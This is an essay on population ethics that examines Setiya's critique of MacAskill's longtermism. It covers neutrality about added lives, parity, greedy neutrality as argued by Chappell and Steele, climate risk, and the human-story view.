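The most technical of MacAskill's arguments comes, as he acknowledges in an endnote, from John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004). Wolfendale describes the version in *What We Owe the Future*. A couple are thinking of having a child, but the mother has a vitamin deficiency. They can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait until she has taken supplements and have a child without migraines. If they wait, they will have a different child, so they can't be said to spare the first one anything. Suppose that either child would have a good enough life. The argument then goes:

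1. If neutrality is true, having the child with migraines is neither better nor worse than having no child. So the two outcomes are equally good.
2. For the same reason, having the child without migraines and having no child are equally good.
3. If two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are as good as each other.
4. So having a child with migraines is exactly as good as having a child without them.
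5. But it is plainly better to have the child without migraines.
6. Therefore neutrality is false.

Wolfendale calls this "a truly, characteristically bad argument". He says MacAskill overlooks the possibility of a conditional obligation: *if* you have a child, you should have one without migraines. This is surely part of what the couple ought to think, and it doesn't commit them to having a child. But MacAskill is asking which outcomes are better, and you can't settle that with a rule about what to do. Wolfendale would say that MacAskill is wrong to treat every choice as a matter of ranking outcomes. Setiya answers the argument while still comparing outcomes.

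The problem is in the first two steps, where MacAskill moves from "neither better nor worse" to "equally good". Hyde points out that this inference requires completeness, the assumption that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Setiya rejects completeness. He thinks having a child with a good enough life is *on a par* with having no child, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal in value.

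His example, which he calls frivolous, is a choice of career. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good "regardless of the pay". Suppose that neither career is better than the other when the philosopher would earn $60,000. A philosophy job that pays $65,000 is better than one that pays $60,000, but it need not be better than being a poet. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value at the lower salary, any raise would have made philosophy the better choice. Because they were not equal, a small raise can still leave neither career better than the other.

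The couple's choice has the same structure. Having no child corresponds to the poet, and the two possible children correspond to the two salaries. Having either child is on a par with having none, yet having the child without migraines is better than having the other. Steele gives a numerical example. Suppose two people have well-being of 2 and 3, and we can add a third person at either 4 or 5. Adding the person at 5 is better than adding the person at 4, but neither addition is better or worse than adding nobody.

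A commenter on Chappell's essay objected that Setiya "completely ignores that this view violates transitivity". "Taller than" is a transitive relation because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Chappell rejects neutrality, but he defended Setiya against this objection, replying that the whole point of parity, which the philosopher Ruth Chang developed, is that it is not meant to be transitive.

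Setiya can hold that "better than" and "exactly as good as" are both transitive. Only parity isn't transitive on his view, and we already accept this in ordinary choices, such as between careers. He therefore doesn't have to say that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Chappell is right that this would be a serious problem, since someone with those preferences might never settle on an option. Setiya does give up completeness, but MacAskill's argument gives us no independent reason to keep it.

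Setiya's career example shows that two good outcomes can be on a par without being equal, which is enough to answer the charge of incoherence. But parity usually ends when one option improves enough. If the philosopher's salary rose to $10 million a year, many people would conclude that philosophy had become the better choice. On the version of neutrality that Steele describes, adding a new person never makes the world better, however wonderful that person's life would be. Setiya needs a further argument to show that an extra life remains on a par with no life however good it gets.

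Steele notes that Broome himself thinks neutrality has to be understood as a claim about incommensurate outcomes, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Parity is one way to explain this relation. The argument MacAskill borrowed therefore refutes only a version of neutrality that defenders of neutrality don't need. Broome, Steele and Chappell all think the remaining version has seriously unwelcome consequences, but their objections don't show that it is incoherent.

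### What Setiya concedes

Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake", because extra lives do not in themselves make the world better. Small risks of extinction then no longer outweigh every other consideration. He adds that we should aim to improve the lives of whoever will exist, or to look after the people who will fare worse, and not to increase the number of good lives.

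This leaves much of MacAskill's practical programme intact. Setiya allows that we may be doing much less than we should about the risk of a lethal pandemic, nuclear war or value lock-in, which is MacAskill's term for one set of values becoming fixed for an extremely long time, perhaps because powerful AI systems preserve it. We can worry about these risks without thinking that a larger population is better. A pandemic or a nuclear war could kill billions of people who are already alive, and a locked-in tyranny would be terrible for the people living under it, whoever they turned out to be.

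Setiya also complains that MacAskill isn't worried enough about catastrophes that humanity would survive. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Population ethics*, Setiya writes that "what is most alarming in his approach is how little he is alarmed". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set its Doomsday Clock at 100 seconds to midnight, then the closest it had ever been. Yet MacAskill, citing a study he commissioned, thinks society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of us. He is optimistic about our chances of surviving seven degrees of warming or more, and says that even at fifteen degrees the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions".

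Setiya finds this shocking, partly because it conflicts with other credible claims. He writes that the world was last six degrees warmer than in preindustrial times during the Permian-Triassic extinction, 251 million years ago, when more than 90 percent of species died out. He also cites the journalist Mark Lynas, who warns that at six degrees of warming the oceans would lose their oxygen and release methane that could feed roving firestorms.

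The Permian comparison is mistaken as it stands. The early Eocene, around 50 million years ago, had no extinction on that scale, though it was at least ten degrees warmer than preindustrial times. Seven degrees would still be dangerous, because warming over a century or two would leave farms, cities and ecosystems far less time to adapt. MacAskill's claim about crops is also narrower than it sounds, because crops can fail from drought, flooding or pests at temperatures that would not kill them directly, and a society can collapse while food still grows in most regions. Setiya's complaint is stronger without the geology. Someone who asks mainly whether humanity would recover can easily end up treating billions of deaths as merely a setback.

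### Common humanity and AI

MacAskill considers whether AI systems might one day replace us. On Hyde's reading, he thinks that even AI destroying humanity would not be a crisis as long as the artificial civilisation that followed was not morally bankrupt. Setiya writes in his review that morality isn't made by us, since we can't just decide on the moral truth, but it is made *for* us: "it rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share".

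The remark fits Setiya's earlier work. In *Knowing Right from Wrong* he rejected simple theories on which our judgments create the moral facts, and traced moral knowledge to human nature. In *Humanism* he argued that being human matters morally in its own right. If he is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might not discover the moral truth by reasoning alone, because it would lack the nature that makes such knowledge possible for us. We also could not regard a civilisation of machines as simply continuing humanity's moral life.

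Setiya's remark leaves open how capable AI systems will become and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. If anything, it gives us a reason to worry about handing them power, because we could not count on them to share our moral outlook. It doesn't rule out training them to behave well, since a system might follow human moral standards without sharing the human nature on which Setiya thinks those standards rest. It also doesn't settle whether an AI system could suffer, or whether its suffering would matter. Setiya gives special weight to human beings without denying that a pig's pain counts, and he could take the same view of a machine that felt pain.

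## Replies to the review and Setiya's later statements

Parity makes neutrality consistent, but Richard Yetter Chappell and Katie Steele both replied to Setiya's review by pointing to consequences of neutrality that few people would accept.

### Chappell's objections

Chappell accuses Setiya of offering a false choice. Setiya rejects the total view because it leads to the repugnant conclusion, then turns to neutrality without mentioning its drawbacks, so readers may think it has none.

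Chappell finds two of its implications worse than the repugnant conclusion. One is that a future utopia is, in prospect, no better than a lifeless rock. The other is that a good enough party for the people alive now could more than make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. By the same reasoning, a good enough party in Cleopatra's time could have more than made up for the loss of all later generations, including everyone alive today.

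In the comments on Chappell's essay, one reader objected that a party makes the choice look frivolous, when people who already exist may have much more at stake, such as their freedom, time with the people they love, or their lives. Another pointed out that people now alive want humanity to continue, and that they plant trees and work on science, art and institutions partly because they expect civilisation to continue. Those wishes can count under neutrality, so it straightforwardly implies that there should be no future people only if nobody wants any. This is a good answer to the question of what we should do now, but Chappell is asking whether losing utopia would matter apart from what we happen to want. He adds that the party might be good enough to change our minds.

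The same reader thought that the Cleopatra example misleads us, because we picture losing lives we already have. If Cleopatra had ended humanity, we would never have existed to miss anything. Chappell replied that he was appealing to our gladness at having come into existence, not to our fear of death. The reader answered that people can be glad to exist without thinking it important to create more people like themselves. Setiya says much the same about welcoming a child once she is born.

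Chappell can also explain why existing people seem to come first. If you can either give a lollipop to Ann, who exists, or create Ben and give him one, you have more reason to give it to Ann. Neutrality would explain this, but so would having two reasons to help Ann, one for her own sake and one because it makes the world better, and only the second kind of reason to create Ben. So although Setiya relies on the common feeling that the living have priority when he compares the death of 99 percent of people with extinction, that feeling doesn't show that new happy lives are worth nothing.

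Neutrality doesn't even give Setiya quite what he wanted. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because it doesn't rank the vast population with barely tolerable lives above the smaller one with excellent lives. But it makes the two populations on a par, whereas most people who find the conclusion repugnant think the smaller population is better. Chappell wants a theory that ranks utopia above both the vast, drab population and the barren rock. The total view ranks it above only the rock, and neutrality ranks it above neither. He hopes for a view on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows, or on which the most excellent lives have special importance, though he admits that such views have serious problems too.

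Chappell's last argument concerns a single life. A life of enormously many barely pleasant moments could contain more total well-being than a century in utopia, yet hardly anyone would choose it. Neutrality doesn't solve this problem, because if we were neutral about extra good time, we would have to say that an early death does no harm. Chappell concludes that we need some other way to weigh quantity against quality within a life, and asks why we shouldn't use it for populations as well.

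Setiya has grounds for treating the cases differently. Someone who dies at thirty loses the years she would have had, while a person who is never conceived loses nothing. He also relies on the unity of a life elsewhere, when he allows trade-offs between pains within one life but rejects them between strangers. Chappell's parallel shows that neutrality can't be a general theory of quantity and quality, but Setiya never offered it as one.

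### Do we need to rank populations?

One respondent to Chappell rejects the whole exercise, arguing that these puzzles trouble only people who want a formal theory of value. The respondent's target is Parfit's "mere addition" argument, which starts with 10 billion extremely happy people. Adding a separate world of people who are merely very happy surely makes things no worse. Evening out everyone's well-being at a level that makes the total and the average slightly higher then seems an improvement. Repeating these steps often enough leads to an immense population whose lives are barely worth living.

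The respondent doubts that well-being always comes in increments small enough for every step. A more basic doubt is whether the numbers correspond to anything. We can judge one concretely described society better than another without believing that every possible population has a place on a single impartial scale. Someone who makes only such judgments is not inconsistent until an opponent finds two that conflict.

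Chappell replied that this gives up on ethical theory rather than offering a better one. That may be true, but many sensible people do without a theory of value. Setiya can do so less easily, because he argues in the review about which outcomes are better, worse or on a par. And Steele's problem for neutrality requires only a few comparisons among three people.

### Greedy neutrality

Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, quotes Setiya's conclusion that the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake and argues that neutrality won't give him the common-sense results he expects. She builds on John Broome's point that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that added lives can cancel out gains or losses to people who already exist. Her example, taken from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, has four outcomes, with numbers that stand for each person's well-being.

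| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

Consider a change from D to F. The second person drops from 4 to 3, and a third person comes into existence.

1. E is the same as D except for one added person with a life worth living. By neutrality, D is not better than E.
2. F is better than E. The same three people exist in both, and in F they have more well-being in total (9 against 8) and share it equally.
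3. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, because "better than" is transitive.
4. So D is not better than F.

If nobody were added, the second person's loss would make things worse, since G is worse than D. Adding the third person was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled the loss.

The same reasoning applies to gains. Moving from G to E raises the second person from 3 to 4 and adds a third person at 1. If E were better than G, then F, which is better than E, would also be better than G. But F is just G with one more person, so by neutrality it is not better than G. E is therefore not better than G overall, despite the second person's gain.

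Broome concluded from this that "global warming is probably not bad, but neutral". He reasoned that warming will probably change how many people live, and that if changes in population are neutral, their neutrality will cancel out the harm. Steele thinks Broome goes too far, because he seems to assume that even populations of the same size must be compared by asking who in particular gains or loses. If we compare them by total well-being instead, added lives cancel a loss to present people only when those lives contain enough well-being to make up for it. A great many lives barely worth living could still offset a very large loss, which is close to what people disliked in the total view.

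Gains are harder to protect, which Steele illustrates with Setiya's own comparison of world peace, the death of 99 percent of people and extinction. Neutrality gives Setiya the small gap he wanted between the death of 99 percent and extinction, since the two are plausibly on a par. But it plausibly puts peace and extinction on a par too, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and later generations would have excellent lives.

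A two-person example shows why. One person represents everyone now alive, and the other represents everyone who might live later. With extinction, the first has a well-being of 1 and the second never exists. With peace, both have 10. In a third outcome, the first has 1 and the second has 100. Judged by total well-being, this outcome is better than peace, by 101 to 20. If peace were better than extinction, the third outcome would therefore be better than extinction too. But it differs from extinction only by the addition of the second person, and neutrality implies that adding her can't be an improvement, however happy she is. So peace is not better than extinction.

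The same reasoning corrects Chappell's example of the party. If adding a life were exactly as good as not adding one, a party before extinction would make extinction the better outcome. On the version of neutrality Setiya defends, the party is too small a gain to do that, and the two futures are on a par. This conclusion is less outrageous than the one Chappell alleged, but it is still not very reassuring.

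Setiya might say that the third outcome is so unequal that it isn't better than peace. To block the argument in general, though, he would have to hold that no benefit to future people, however large or widely shared, could outweigh the present generation's loss. His refusal to add up strangers' minor pains doesn't support that claim, because the benefits here aren't trivial. Alternatively, he could limit neutrality to ordinary good lives, so that adding a wonderful life is an improvement. Peace would then be better than extinction. But if trillions of future people had lives above that limit, their value would count in the longtermist's sum again and could dominate it.

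Steele later wrote a chapter on the subject, "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to a student's response, *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, the chapter distinguishes neutrality with no upper limit from a moderate version whose limit is not far above zero. The student objects that we could apply the moderate version only if we could estimate how well people in the far future will live. That is a fair worry, but anyone who wants to know whether a policy will improve those people's lives faces the same problem.

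In the abstract of her 2022 seminar, Steele advises critics to challenge longtermists' empirical assumptions instead of their moral principles. Wilkinson reaches a similar view in *How to neglect the long term* by proving a series of impossibility results. Rejecting longtermism whatever the facts turn out to be creates such severe theoretical problems that Wilkinson suspects accepting it would create less severe ones. Critics do have empirical assumptions to challenge. The sum in Setiya's review, for example, depends on humanity surviving every later danger as well.

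Steele also mentions, more tentatively, the assumptions about how to decide under uncertainty. A critic might refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits govern a decision. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that this also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose you have a year to live and can swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9 percent chance of ten years and otherwise kills you at once. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and your chance of surviving by 0.999. Every ticket looks worth taking, yet after 10,000 of them your chance of surviving is less than one in 20,000. If you stop at some point, you turn down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, but if you never stop, you almost certainly die. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

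### Longtermism without the value of added lives

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers what would follow if neutrality were true. You wouldn't regard the absence of future generations "in itself as a moral loss", he writes, but you would still want to protect civilisation for the sake of people alive today, and perhaps for the art and science it would go on to produce. Making the future good for as long as civilisation lasts might also seem much more important than making it long. On this reply, Setiya's objection weakens the case against extinction but still leaves longtermists with much to do, such as limiting climate change and preventing an authoritarian government from using AI to entrench itself.

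Setiya similarly concludes that we should care about improving the lives of those who will exist. Greedy neutrality is a problem for both of them. Suppose that cutting emissions would leave 10 billion people in 2200 with a well-being of 60, while failing to cut them would leave 9 billion with 40. Adding a billion people with a well-being of 300 to the second future would give it the higher total, so the argument about peace and extinction applies again. Setiya therefore cannot call the first future better if neutrality has no upper limit.

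Setiya can answer by saying less about outcomes. As City Journal observes, MacAskill and some other philosophers judge situations first, then judge actions by the situations they bring about, while others think ethics is mainly about actions, intentions and character. Setiya's virtue theory puts him closer to the second group. A good person who knows that people will be living in 2200 wants them to live well, however many there are, and doesn't need to rank the possible populations first. This seems to be his best way to keep the review's conclusion, but it would mean that he should not have relied so heavily on the claim that extra lives fail to make the world *better*.

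MacAskill has since given more attention to the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, he argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter at least as much as ensuring that we do. Part of his reasoning is that if we have an 80 percent chance of surviving but would achieve only a tenth of what we could, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 percent, while achieving everything possible if we survive would raise it to 80. In arguing this he has not conceded Setiya's point, because the argument works just as well if much of the value of a good future comes from the number of happy people in it.

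There is also a practical reason to distinguish preventing extinction from changing humanity's long-term values. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) suggested that more people will support the first, which makes it easier to achieve and leaves the second more neglected. Setiya's review supports the point about extinction, since he rejects the longtermist's calculation but still thinks we may be doing far too little about pandemics and nuclear war.

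### The human story

In a December 2022 talk to Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, Setiya proposed an alternative to counting lives. According to the organisers' summary, *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022), he credited longtermism with drawing attention to our global responsibilities but objected that it puts hypothetical future goods ahead of present harms and neglects systemic injustice. He said that population size doesn't matter in itself and that we should care about "the continuation of the human story". He added that survival alone isn't enough, because "we have unfinished business": the world is still unjust, there is much we don't know, and people have not yet been free to create and love as fully as they could.

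Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, had also criticised the book's treatment of injustice, and had recommended Setiya's review to readers interested in MacAskill's theory of value. MacAskill writes that warming of seven to ten degrees would be a "colossal injustice" to poor tropical countries that did little to cause it, then returns to whether civilisation would collapse. Schliesser says the book confronts injustice nowhere else. He grants that MacAskill tells us not to sacrifice present people to an uncertain future. But refraining from sacrificing people is different from repairing harm already done to them, and reparations seem a poor use of money to someone looking for the most good per dollar.

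A longtermist could answer that debts of justice come first and that the sum applies only to what we give beyond them. Setiya describes effective altruism as respecting rights in this way. The answer is coherent, but it concedes a lot. If rich countries owe as much for climate change as Setiya and Schliesser suggest, much of what their citizens now think of as charity is already owed.

Setiya's appeal to the human story largely answers the barren rock objection for people in our position. Extinction now would leave humanity's business unfinished for good, and no party could make up for that. A utopia that grew out of our history would be better than a rock because it would continue the story. This view is compatible with neutrality, which concerns only the value of an added life *in itself*. It also blocks the miniature argument that peace is no better than extinction. That argument required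 two outcomes that differed only by an added person, but on Setiya's view they also differ in whether humanity goes on. The view doesn't help with the climate example, where humanity continues either way.

Valuing the continuation of humanity doesn't restore the longtermist's calculation either. Suppose again that you can save a million people or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Leaving aside the deaths that extinction itself would cause, humanity's continuation would have to be worth more than a trillion lives before you should let the million die. If its value doesn't grow with the number of people who take part, you can think it enormously important without valuing it that highly.

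Chappell's objection still has force where there is no story to continue. Most of us would say that a universe with a happy civilisation unconnected with ours is better than one that has always been lifeless, and "unfinished business" can't be the reason. Setiya would have to accept that neither is better, or allow that flourishing lives have some value wherever they occur. The view also has an uncomfortable implication if machines replace us, since a civilisation of contented machines would presumably not continue the human story, however well it went for them.

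Repairing injustice is telic, so if humanity ever finished the job, it would lose that reason for going on. Creativity and love are atelic, so they could give humanity a reason to continue for as long as it can. This applies the lesson of *Midlife* to the species, and it fits the talk better than the language of unfinished business does. But love and creativity exist only in people's lives, so if it is good for them to continue, it is also good for there to be new people to live such lives, at least enough to keep humanity going. Setiya can then no longer be neutral about whether there is anyone at all, though he can still deny that ten billion people are better than one billion.
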